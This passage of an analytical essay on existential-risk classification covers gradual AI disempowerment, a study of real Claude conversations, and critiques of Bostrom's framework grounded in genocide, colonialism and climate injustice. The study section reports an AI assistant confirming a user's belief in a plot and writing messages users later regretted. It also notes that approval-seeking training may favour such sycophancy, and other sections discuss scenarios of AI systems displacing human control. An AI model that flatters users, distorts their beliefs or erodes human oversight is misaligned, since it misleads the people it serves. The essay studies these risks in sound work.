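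The smaller harms also may not reinforce one another, and some might cancel out. For example, if fake videos taught people to distrust all videos, the next fake would persuade fewer of them. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, shown on her graph as dips in a rising line, but she assumes that the line rises overall.

Other writers have relied on the accumulative hypothesis without testing it. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) claims that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI are likely to cascade into "catastrophic transitions", and compares their effects to those of the industrial revolution. That comparison is as much evidence against the claim as for it, because the industrial revolution caused great hardship and unrest but did not end in a permanent collapse. Greaves lists it as a possible existential eucatastrophe.

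*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) examines risks that develop through repeated chatbot use. It uses the history of social media to argue that these risks deserve attention before they cause an obvious crisis. It presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that every system will follow the same course.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects over so many years. She replies that the complexity is realistic and gives regulators a reason to watch for early warnings in each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. Her proposal could be worth adopting even if the hypothesis is wrong, because manipulation and insecure power grids do harm anyway.

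### How narrow the decisive view was

The contrast between the hypotheses may make earlier work seem narrower than it was. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all writing on AI and existential risk assumed a decisive event, and names several exceptions. She presents that assumption as historically dominant, and the clearest evidence she gives is a quotation from Ord about a single decisive event.

Accounts of gradual AI risk go back years. In 2019, Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machines get ever better at pursuing what people can measure, at the expense of what people want. In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined companies that automate their dealings with one another until they have no commercial reason to protect human beings. Bostrom had already included slow evolutionary decay in his category of "whimpers" in 2002. The charge of narrowness therefore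 applies to the best-known stories about AI, such as the paperclip machine, but not to Bostrom's classification.

### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which people lose control even though the electricity stays on and shops are full. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. If AI could do nearly everything people do, better or more cheaply, these systems would no longer depend on people.

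People can buy what they want mainly because they can earn money. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up about 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A firm that replaces its staff with AI can copy its best AI worker as often as it likes, so a competitor that keeps its human staff may go out of business. People who expect to be replaced have less reason to train for those jobs, which speeds up the replacement.

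Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined everyone who held it used to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could be. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going without human believers. They could also develop persuasive new ideas faster than people learn to resist them.

States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare the states they fear AI could produce with oil-rich states, whose governments can be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on taxing them. But even a dictator with unlimited oil needs human police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police and tax income from AI companies would not depend on its citizens for enforcement or revenue.

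People could use one of these systems to control another for a time, for instance by voting for a government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. But they would then depend on payments from a state that no longer depended on them, while the AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people protect their income by relying more on their control of the state.

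The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's total income might double over thirty years while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. They would then receive only 2 per cent of all income, and most economic activity would serve purposes that nobody chose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even basic necessities, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

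No attack or blackout has to happen at any stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts both scenarios in one class, "gradual or accumulative" loss of control, in which society weakens until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That description fits Kasirzadeh's storm scenario but not a decline without a critical event.

### Which class the outcome falls in

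Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe, and connect it with the whimpers in Bostrom's 2002 paper. The connection is only partly right, because Bostrom's whimpers occur after a posthuman civilisation arises. Disempowerment could begin earlier, with today's companies and governments, so at most it could set humanity on course for a whimper.

Bostrom's 2013 classes fit better, but *Gradual Disempowerment* covers several outcomes that belong in different ones.

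| How gradual disempowerment ends | Bostrom's 2013 class |
|---|---|
| Pollution or war kills everyone and destroys the machines before technological maturity | Human extinction |
| People die out, and machines without consciousness run a technologically mature economy | Flawed realisation (unconsummated) |
| People live comfortably, but a mature economy spends nearly everything on worthless projects for ever | Flawed realisation (unconsummated) |
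| People have no power, but AI systems use mature technology to create nearly as much value as possible | None |

Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Bostrom about the last row. They judge an economy or a state by whether it gives people what they want, and they count the loss of human influence as a loss of potential even if life gets no worse. Bostrom's "humanity" can include machine successors, so he could call it a success if AI systems ran the world wisely and people could never take back control. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes the future valuable would classify the same world as flawed realisation.

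*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical forum post, goes further and suggests that it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI systems that reliably pursue our interests, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If so, whether disempowerment is existential depends on what the AI systems do with their power and whether people could get it back.

In Ord's scheme, the comfortable but wasteful world is clearly an unrecoverable dystopia of the kind that nobody wants but people cannot coordinate to escape. But the case fits poorly with Ord's remark about a single decisive event, because the decline might not contain one.

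### Trying to date the lock-in

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes losses that make one another more likely, so they are easier to count as a single event than unrelated mistakes would be. They might also have a point of no return, even though no particular event would mark it.

Suppose, as a toy model, that human influence is scored from 0 to 100. Each year competitive pressure takes away 5 points, and people use the influence they still have to win back a tenth of their current score, up to the maximum of 100. If they start at 52, they win back 5.2 points and lose 5, so they slowly recover. If they start at 48, they win back 4.8 and lose 5, and the net loss grows every year until they have no influence left after about 34 years.

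In this model, lock-in occurs when the score drops below 50, provided the pressure stays the same. A society that starts at 48 loses only 0.2 points in the first year and still has nearly 45 after ten years, so its members could easily believe that little had changed. The threshold also rises with the pressure. If better AI raised the annual pressure from 5 points to 6, the threshold would rise to 60, and a society with 55 points would pass the point of no return before losing any points.

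Real influence has no such score. Kulveit and colleagues leave the location of the tipping points as an open research question, so nobody can use their account to date the lock-in. Greaves's comparison of two times would let someone say that a catastrophe had happened between, for example, 2030 and 2060 without naming a day. But it needs an estimate of how likely people were to regain control at each date, and that likelihood is what is in dispute.

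The process could also be quick. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, points out that "gradual" here means slow compared with a sudden AI takeover, and could still mean only a few years. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a personal guess of a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. This harm would still be gradual, but it would happen within a single lifetime, much faster than the ten-generation decline of a dispossessed people.

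### What might stop it

If people resisted more as their position worsened, the society with 48 points might recover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both papers omit this possibility because they include feedback that increases the danger but not feedback that limits it, and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the early 1830s. He sees similar resistance today in hunger strikes against AI companies and in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won rules on the use of AI.

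Jedlička somewhat overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh does describe citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account this provokes more surveillance, and she asks when corrective feedback would stop being strong enough. His historical examples are also mixed, since he admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also have an answer to him. They argue that earlier rulers needed workers and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate, and that rulers with capable AI might not need them.

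His point about geography is harder to answer. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different results. Kulveit and colleagues call the disempowerment they fear "global and permanent", but it would be neither if one large region kept people in charge. They reply that such a region would give up some of the economic benefits of AI and could end up weaker than its rivals. This is plausible if the benefits are enormous, but a country can be poorer than its neighbours for a long time and still govern itself.

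Resistance could still end badly. Jedlička expects the approach of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has impoverished. His argument is a reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but not that the future is safe.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether everyone would lose power. Even if wages vanished, some people would still own shares and land, and AI systems could invest the income for them. Competition among easily copied AI workers might keep their earnings low, and governments could tax whatever they did earn. The result would be extreme inequality among people, with a few owners and officials still in charge.

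Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a warning to those owners, because it lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The example shows that property does not guarantee power during rapid growth. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example supports the prediction of a new elite at least as well as the prediction that machines will take over.

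The post also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would know what was coming, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The post guesses that a world in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful goals.

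A co-author took up this question in a forum discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The co-author said the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and was not certain which. Nobody has evidence about diplomats of this kind, so either answer is a guess.

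In a separate discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* itself, a commenter wanted more concrete scenarios and more detail on the facts behind them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though sceptical, attempts a scenario. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who let AI systems pursue pointless projects of their own get ahead of people who don't, and adopt beliefs that excuse doing so. A minority see what is happening, but their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. The post describes the scenario as more convincing than expected, but every step depends on customers continuing to choose the worse product for years while more honest assistants are on sale.

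If most people lost power but a few owners kept it, the typology would give a less definite answer. Bostrom could call the owners' rule a flawed realisation if they wasted nearly everything, but not if they used their wealth well, however little say everyone else had.

The post also objects that a gradual problem gives people a chance to study it as it develops and to use better AI against it, so most of the work can wait. This is sensible advice if the early losses are easy to reverse. In the toy model, it would be bad advice for anyone close to 50 points, and nobody knows how many points they have.

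### A measurement of one step

Evidence about real users is beginning to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when the paper came out. The other two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

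The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person comes to believe something false, makes a value judgement that is not really their own, or acts against their own values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" without the researchers reading people's chats. In a separate check, over 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one grade of a human rater's.

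Most of the ratings measure a conversation's potential to lead to such an effect. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort someone's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

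Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 in a sample of this size) and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

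The problem may not correct itself. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the cause is uncertain because the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average. If companies train their assistants to win approval, they may be training them to produce more such conversations, which is the sort of incentive that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

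None of this is close to showing an irreversible loss. The study covers one product, mostly in one week, and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether the same people became more dependent over time. It also has no comparison with people who took bad advice from friends or websites. Sharma and colleagues say the disempowerment described in Kulveit's paper is more permanent and more structural than anything they measured. They suggest the two are linked because people working with AI outcompete people working alone while drifting from their own values. They did not test this link.

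One sign of harm in this method is a user writing that they should have trusted their own intuition. This is also a sign of recovery, because the user has begun to trust that intuition again. The method would probably miss people who had lost their judgement for good, because they would express no regret.

Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. Any of these could rise for decades and still be reversible. Attempts to reverse them would provide better evidence of lock-in. If a government stopped using its AI advisers and its officials could run the tax system again within a year, the loss of control would have been temporary. If the attempt failed because nobody still understood the tax code, and rival states took advantage of the confusion,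 the case for permanence would be much stronger.

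## The view that harms to particular peoples are left out

The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear would count as existential because it would be both permanent and global. A harm can also be permanent without being global, as it would be if an empire enslaved a people of 10,000 and all their descendants forever. Bostrom's 2013 grid has no clear cell for such a harm, and his critics think the problem extends beyond the grid itself.

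### One scale for people and time

The lower three rows of the grid (personal, local and global) describe how many people a harm affects. The top two describe how long the harm lasts, but Bostrom defines both as effects on humanity. A harm to one distinct group therefore stays in the local row, however long it lasts.

Bostrom lists genocide as local and crushing, but the same cell also covers mass killings that a people survives. If one army kills 50,000 people from a nation of five million and another kills all 50,000 members of a small people, both crimes belong in that cell. A century later, the small people has no descendants, while the large nation still has its language, its songs and millions of children.

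Hereditary enslavement, which is also crushing, is a harder case. If 10,000 people are always in bondage, enslavement crushes 10,000 lives if it ends with the first generation and 400,000 if it lasts for forty. By Bostrom's method of adding up lives, the longer enslavement is forty times as bad, yet both are local and crushing, so they fall in the same cell of his grid. He says that, for a given probability, risks get more serious towards the top right of the grid. He means this only as a rough guide, but the grid does not show a forty-fold difference that his own assumptions imply.

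The loss of a language fits Bostrom's typology worst. Bostrom puts the destruction of one original Picasso in the pan-generational row, presumably because no later generation will be able to see it, and grades the harm as imperceptible. A dead language seems to belong in the same cell, since no later generation will hear it in daily use and most of humanity will barely notice. But for a woman who cannot understand a recording of her grandmother, the harm is local and endurable. Even if the loss goes in both cells, neither covers a harm that her descendants will keep bearing and other people will hardly feel.

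### Torres's separate scales

In 2015, Torres proposed splitting scope into spatial and temporal parts. One example is a survivable germline mutation, a genetic change that parents pass on to their children. It starts with one person and can continue through their descendants indefinitely, but the 2008 version of the grid had no cell for a harm that was both personal and transgenerational.

In Torres's typology, a harm is generational if it lasts for one or a few generations, and transgenerational if it is more or less permanent. It is also either endurable or terminal. Torres uses "terminal" in its dictionary sense, so a population is either extinct or still in existence.

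| Case | Bostrom's 2013 grid | Torres's typology |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide that leaves no survivors | Local, crushing | Local, transgenerational, terminal |
| Hereditary enslavement that never ends | Local, crushing | Local, transgenerational, endurable |
| Loss of a language | Local and endurable for the speakers' descendants, pan-generational and imperceptible for others | Local, transgenerational, endurable |

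Torres's typology separates space from time, so it has a category for permanent harm to one people. However, under the strict meaning of "terminal", endless slavery and the loss of a language both count as "endurable". Torres can answer that endurable harms vary in degree and that anyone may subdivide them.

The time scale also lacks a category between brief and permanent, where many of the harms in this dispute belong, such as slavery that lasts for ten generations and then ends. Torres explains temporal scope by how many people a harm affects over a stretch of time, so this scale counts victims too. A harm to a people of 10,000 over forty generations has as many victims as a harm to a city of 400,000 in a single generation, but a scale of duration alone would distinguish them.

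Even perfect scales for classifying harms would not change which harms count as existential risks. Torres counts every harm of global spatial scope as a global catastrophic risk, but only extinction and the worst permanent global harms as existential risks. One of Torres's examples, the disappearance of the Maldives under rising seas, falls into neither category. The revised typology describes permanent local harms better than Bostrom's does, but it gives no new reason to prioritize them.

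### Terminal for a people, a ripple for humankind

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom calls such harms local terminal risks, and he applies the term to cities as well as peoples. In his view, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential, but it might be a local terminal risk for the cities most likely to be targeted. Since a terminal harm need not kill, the term could also cover a people that survives but loses its land or language.

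He does little more with the idea. In the same paper, he describes history's worst disasters, including smallpox, as "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole. But smallpox helped to destroy entire peoples in the Americas after Europeans brought it there, so for those peoples it was terminal.

Bostrom supports the remark by claiming that these disasters did not significantly change the total amount of human suffering or happiness, and that they did not determine the long-term fate of the species. Nobody can be sure of the second claim. The European conquest of the Americas is not on his list, but it determined which languages and governments would dominate two continents. Beckstead's example of a trajectory change, the United States Constitution, depended on settlers having taken the land, so it is hard to hold that the Constitution had lasting effects but the dispossession had none.

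Bostrom's case for studying existential risks separately also applies, on a smaller scale, to local terminal risks. He argues that humanity has learned to manage earthquakes and epidemics by trial and error but cannot learn from a disaster it does not survive. A people cannot learn from its own annihilation either. Outsiders can learn from it, but only after the victims are dead, as when governments adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948.

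### Genocide as a remaking of humanity

In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods attack Bostrom's remark about ripples. They object that he sets the threshold for existential risk so high that nothing in recorded history meets it. They find this callous, and think it comes close to excusing the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that some of humanity would survive. They exaggerate when they write that nobody would be left to verify a qualifying event, because permanent stagnation, for example, would qualify and leave survivors.

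In their best argument, Schuster and Woods accept Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. They write that people who commit genocide seek "a permanent remaking of the human condition". The perpetrators want to eliminate some ways of being human and impose another under new rules. If so, the perpetrators are trying to constrain humanity's potential for ever, which is what Bostrom says an existential catastrophe does. Schuster and Woods quote the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for testing changes in human nature.

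This argument works well for killers who want to rule the world and have some chance of succeeding. If the Nazis had permanently conquered every other state, Bostrom could have called this an existential catastrophe, and his 2002 list of existential risks includes a repressive totalitarian regime that controls the whole world. The argument works less well for a government that wants to clear one valley of one people. That government would permanently remove a way of being human, but Bostrom also requires the loss to humanity's potential to be drastic.

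Many such losses could add up to a drastic one. Suppose that part of humanity's potential lies in the variety of its ways of life, and that there are 5,000 equally valuable ones. Destroying one removes 0.02 per cent of the original variety, but destroying 2,500 over several centuries removes half. Schuster and Woods quote the Native American activist Winona LaDuke, who writes that over 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere and that one more disappears from the Amazon rainforest every year.

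Someone who values human variety for its own sake could therefore call this whole history existential, or at least say it is becoming so. This would not persuade people who value only the well-being of individuals, or those who expect new ways of life to appear as fast as old ones vanish.

Schuster and Woods also suggest that genocide endangers everyone, because it shows that nothing in the human condition prevents people from destroying one another. Ord could accept this by treating a readiness to commit genocide as a risk factor, but he would then be counting it for its effect on humanity's prospects, which is not the complaint the victims would make.

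Another dispute is over which subjects are neglected. Bostrom reported in 2013 that a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but they also found 7,166 on genocide. They accuse existential risk researchers of ignoring the research on genocide. The figures show that this research is plentiful, but not whether existential risk researchers have read it. They also give Bostrom a little support, because on this measure genocide is far less neglected than extinction.

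### Worlds that have already ended

Schuster and Woods quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the hardships that many others most dread from the climate crisis. His examples include ecosystem collapse, economic crashes, relocation and cultural disintegration, all caused by colonialism. He adds that Indigenous peoples already see themselves as living after an apocalypse. Bostrom, by contrast, writes that there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a large asteroid or comet.

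Whyte and Bostrom can both be right, because Bostrom is concerned with humanity and its future, while Whyte is concerned with the land, institutions and relationships in which a particular people lives. A people's world, in this sense, can end even if many of its members survive.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world people expect to end. *The End of the World, for Whom?* answers a similar question from experience, describing a family, and colleagues in a climate justice movement led by people of colour, who "have grown up out of these shattered post-apocalyptic worlds". Alarm about a coming apocalypse also reminds them how little attention their own losses received. *Whose Apocalypse?* argues that popular Western stories about the end of the world act as a form of white property, because they claim sole ownership of the idea and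 reserve the future for Western fantasies.

Schuster and Woods argue that Bostrom tells the same story as popular accounts, since he dates the first human-made existential risk to the atomic bomb. If he does, the argument about those accounts could also apply to his typology. Drawing on Whyte, they argue that treating the present danger as unprecedented distances people from past genocides and makes Indigenous knowledge about survival seem less valuable.

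That knowledge could help anyone studying whether people can recover from a collapse. A community that kept its ceremonies and seed stocks through a forced march has solved problems that most writers on collapse have only imagined. But such communities survived while other societies were still functioning, and after a global collapse there would be no neighbours with intact harvests or spare medicine.

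The critics also disagree about whether to use the language of apocalypse. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among green thinkers who suggest that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis, and adds that other political theorists have recently tried to reclaim the apocalypse and defend its value. Writers who call colonisation an apocalypse want people to recognise more world-endings, including past ones. That aim is hard to reconcile with the advice to stop thinking about politics in terms of the end of the world.

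### Slow violence and unequal responsibility

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon gave the name "slow violence" to harms that are easier to overlook than a massacre. Slow violence is destruction that happens gradually and out of sight. Its effects are delayed and scattered across time and place, so people usually don't think of it as violence.

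In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemicals from the abandoned plant contaminated nearby groundwater for decades. Bostrom's 2002 list of familiar hazards includes Bhopal alongside Chernobyl. An account that covers only the night of the leak would leave out a family that moved to the district fifteen years later and drank contaminated well water.

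Nixon's term "slow violence" implies that the harm has perpetrators, which "risk" does not. But it describes how a harm happens and leaves open how the harm ends, so it does not correspond to any of Bostrom's classes. Schuster and Woods complain that Bostrom mentions this kind of damage only occasionally and looks mainly for quick and dramatic risks. His definition does allow for slow harms, though. It excludes the poisoning of one district's wells because the rest of humanity keeps its potential.

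Natalie Jones connects slow harm with unequal responsibility in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people produced 52 per cent of carbon emissions and the poorest half produced 7 per cent. Per person, the richest tenth emitted about 37 times as much as the poorest half. The countries most exposed to the damage tend to be poor and to have contributed little to it. Jones also cites research finding that global warming has probably increased economic inequality worldwide by 25 per cent over the past fifty years, because it has helped growth in cool countries and slowed it in warm ones.

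Jones thinks writers on catastrophic risk overlook this, including some who wanted the field to take slow causes seriously. In her examples, Ord describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices, and Kuhlemann describes it as the result of people behaving as they normally do. Liu, Lauta and Maas treat it as an indirect effect of arrangements society made for other purposes. None of these descriptions distinguishes people who emit a lot, such as a family with two cars and a swimming pool, from people who emit little, such as a family without electricity.

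Jones argues that the omission leads to bad policy. Since climate negotiations began, the United States and other rich countries have pressed every country to cut emissions while offering poor ones little help. Poor countries refused, and thirty years of deadlock followed. Measures against climate change can also do the most harm to people who did least to cause it. For example, governments in many countries have displaced marginalised communities to build hydroelectric reservoirs.

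This is a good argument for studying who causes a danger, who suffers from it and who pays to prevent it, but it does not require a new definition of existential risk. A researcher could follow all of Jones's advice and still agree with Bostrom that losing one country's coast to the sea would leave humanity's potential largely intact.

### When a community or a state is what might cease to exist

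Some climate researchers want a different definition. *The existential risk space of climate change*, by Christian Huggel and colleagues (2022), defines existential risks as threats to the existence of a subject, which can be a person, a community, a state or humanity. Threats to the subject's survival or basic needs qualify, but damage to well-being alone normally does not.

This definition includes much more than Bostrom's local terminal risks. A drought that left one district without drinking water for a year would threaten basic needs there, even if the rains came back and everybody recovered. Huggel and colleagues have therefore relaxed the requirements of permanence and global scope.

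People in small island states have obvious reasons to use the word this way. Jones lists the five countries at greatest overall climate risk in a 2019 index, and four are island states: Vanuatu, Antigua and Barbuda, Tonga and Solomon Islands. Storms may do such a country serious harm long before the sea covers it. After Cyclone Pam struck Vanuatu in 2015, the cost of rebuilding raised government debt from 21 to 39 per cent of national output. A few more storms like Pam could leave a government unable to repair its ports and hospitals.

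Vanuatu led the campaign to ask the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, what states must do about climate change. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the Court called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions". It also considered states that might lose their land, and said that once a state exists, losing one of its constituent elements would not necessarily end its statehood.

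A state, its land and its people can therefore have different fates. In a hypothetical case, an atoll country's islands become uninhabitable in 2090, and its 12,000 people move to three foreign cities. Their government keeps its seat at the United Nations and sells licences to fish around the drowned reefs. By 2150 the islanders' grandchildren are richer than their ancestors ever were, but hardly any of them speak the language. The state still exists in law and nobody died, but the homeland is permanently lost. Applying Huggel's definition requires deciding whether the subject is the state, the community or each islander. Bostrom could call the case locally terminal if the islanders irreversibly lost the kind of life they aspired to.

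The Court's phrase does not help in choosing between the definitions, although "planetary proportions" sounds more like Bostrom's usage than Huggel's. The judges were deciding what states owe to one another and did not estimate the chance that humanity will die out or lose most of its potential.

### From a classification to a ranking

Defenders of Bostrom's usage can reply that using a term for threats to humanity as a whole doesn't mean denying anyone's loss. Doctors call an outbreak a pandemic only if it spreads across much of the world. A doctor who says that an Ebola outbreak in one country is not a pandemic is not belittling the deaths it caused. Writers also need a term for threats to everyone, and they would have to invent another if "existential risk" came to include threats to any town or tribe.

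The reply would be enough if "existential risk" were only a label, but maxipok also gives existential risk priority over other harms. Doctors have no comparable rule telling them to maximise the probability of avoiding pandemics and to treat every other disease as secondary. In the list of policy implications that opens the 2013 paper, Bostrom writes that a moral case can be made that reducing existential risk is "strictly more important than any other global public good". Cremer and Kemp say that the approach they criticise includes an overwhelming moral obligation to avoid existential catastrophe, through exceptional actions if necessary, though they add that not every publication supports every part of the approach.

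On Bostrom's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, killing a people of two million is about as bad, in lives directly lost, as raising the risk of human extinction by one fifty-millionth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate extinction risk that precisely. In any decision that might affect both, a guess about extinction risk would nearly always outweigh the fate of the two million.

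The calculation counts only the people killed, not their descendants. On Bostrom's assumptions, this is reasonable if other people take the descendants' place. Suppose the killers' children settle the empty valley, and a generation later two million people live there as happily as the victims' children would have. Every later generation then has the same total value as it would have had without the genocide, so the calculation counts the permanent loss of a people as a loss lasting one generation.

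This result comes from counting only individual lives, so a better grid would not change it. A critic who thinks something else was lost has to say that a people has value beyond the lives of its members. Philosophers often say this about humanity. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns says that writers on extinction use the word "humanity" in at least two ways. It can mean all living human beings, or something more than the people alive at any time, such as human achievements, abilities and relationships.

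Finneron-Burns discusses a case by the philosopher Johann Frick in which every generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. Suppose a government takes all the children of one people from their parents and raises them with no knowledge of their language or history. The children may live long and comfortable lives. But if Frick is right about humanity, it is hard to deny that the government has destroyed much of what made them a people. Whether "humanity" means the species or what Frick thinks would be lost, the loss of one people is not the end of it. The argument therefore supports taking such losses seriously but doesn't show that they are existential in Bostrom's sense.

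Critics who widened the definition to include threats to any people, as Huggel and colleagues do, would find it nearly impossible to keep using maxipok. There are thousands of peoples, and a measure that protected one could easily endanger another. For example, maxipok would not settle whether to build a dam that saved a delta nation from floods by submerging a hill people's only valley.

It makes more sense to keep Bostrom's definition and limit what people may do to reduce existential risk. Most people think that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. A government could likewise refuse to destroy or expel a people, even if doing so would lower existential risk by a tiny amount. Bostrom accepts other moral ends, which leaves room for such a limit, but he does not say how much weight they should have. It is therefore unclear whether his view would protect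 a people whose island was the best site for an asteroid-defence base.

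## Evidence on whether lasting harms become permanent

Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires a permanent loss, so even ten generations of poverty could count only if the people affected never recovered. Economists have measured how long the effects of slavery, forced labour and bombing last, and climate scientists have estimated how long sea levels will keep rising. The economic evidence covers a few centuries at most, so anyone who calls a social harm permanent also needs a reason to think it will not end later.

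### How a harm could last for ever

Suppose that a harm has a constant 1 per cent chance of ending in each century. On average it will last 100 centuries, or 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have been writing. But the chance that it lasts a million years is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or roughly 2 in 10⁴⁴. About 400 generations would live under such a harm with good reason to think it permanent, even though it would eventually end.

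A harm has a serious chance of lasting for ever only if its chance of reversal falls towards zero fast enough. If that chance is 1 per cent in the first century and halves every century afterwards, the harm has a 98 per cent chance of never ending. If it instead falls to a half of 1 per cent in the second century, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on, the harm is certain to end eventually, although it has a 91 per cent chance of surviving for a million years.

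| Chance of ending in each century | Still there after 200 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 98.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | Practically 0% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 98.5% | 97.1% | 94.9% | 90.7% |
| 1%, then half as much every century | 98.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

After two centuries, the three harms are almost equally likely to still exist, even though one is certain to end and another is almost certainly permanent. An observer who knew only that a harm had lasted 200 years could not tell which one it was.

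The chance of reversing a lasting harm could fall if a regime gets better at watching its opponents, or if the last people who remember the old arrangements die. It could rise if neighbours lose interest in an old feud, or if somebody invents a cheap way to clean poisoned soil.

Bostrom reasons similarly about recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds. He argues that the longer the period considered, the more likely something will break the pattern, and he says the same of plateauing. An exception might be a surveillance state that blocks new technology. He suggests such a state could also keep power by manipulating people's brain chemistry.

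Bostrom points out that a cycle of collapses could end either in a breakout towards technological maturity or in unrecovered collapse and perhaps extinction. If a stagnant world had a 1 per cent chance of each outcome in every century, it would last about 5,000 years on average, and half the time it would end in unrecovered collapse.

The same is true of a single people. Suppose that in each century a dispossessed people has a 1 per cent chance of regaining its land and a 3 per cent chance of disappearing as a people. It would then be three times as likely to disappear as to recover, and the harm "ends" either way. A historian who later surveyed the surviving peoples would miss those that had disappeared, and so would overestimate how often dispossessed peoples recover.

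### Slave exports and modern incomes

Economists have looked for the effects of old harms in modern data. *Persistence studies* (Cioni, Federico and Vasta, 2022) counts 75 articles published in ten leading economics journals since 2001 that trace present conditions to distant causes.

One of the best-known studies is Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008). Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 12 million people from Africa across the Atlantic and another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Nunn estimated how many came from the territory of each modern country. He used shipping records to find the ports they left from, and documents such as slave registers and court records to find the ethnic origins of a sample of the captives. For example, if 100,000 people left the ports of a coastal country, and the sample contained four people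 from that country for every one from its inland neighbour, he would assign 80,000 to the coastal country and 20,000 to the neighbour. He checked the method on three samples for which both port and ethnicity were known, and it correctly identified the origins of 83 to 98 per cent of the people.

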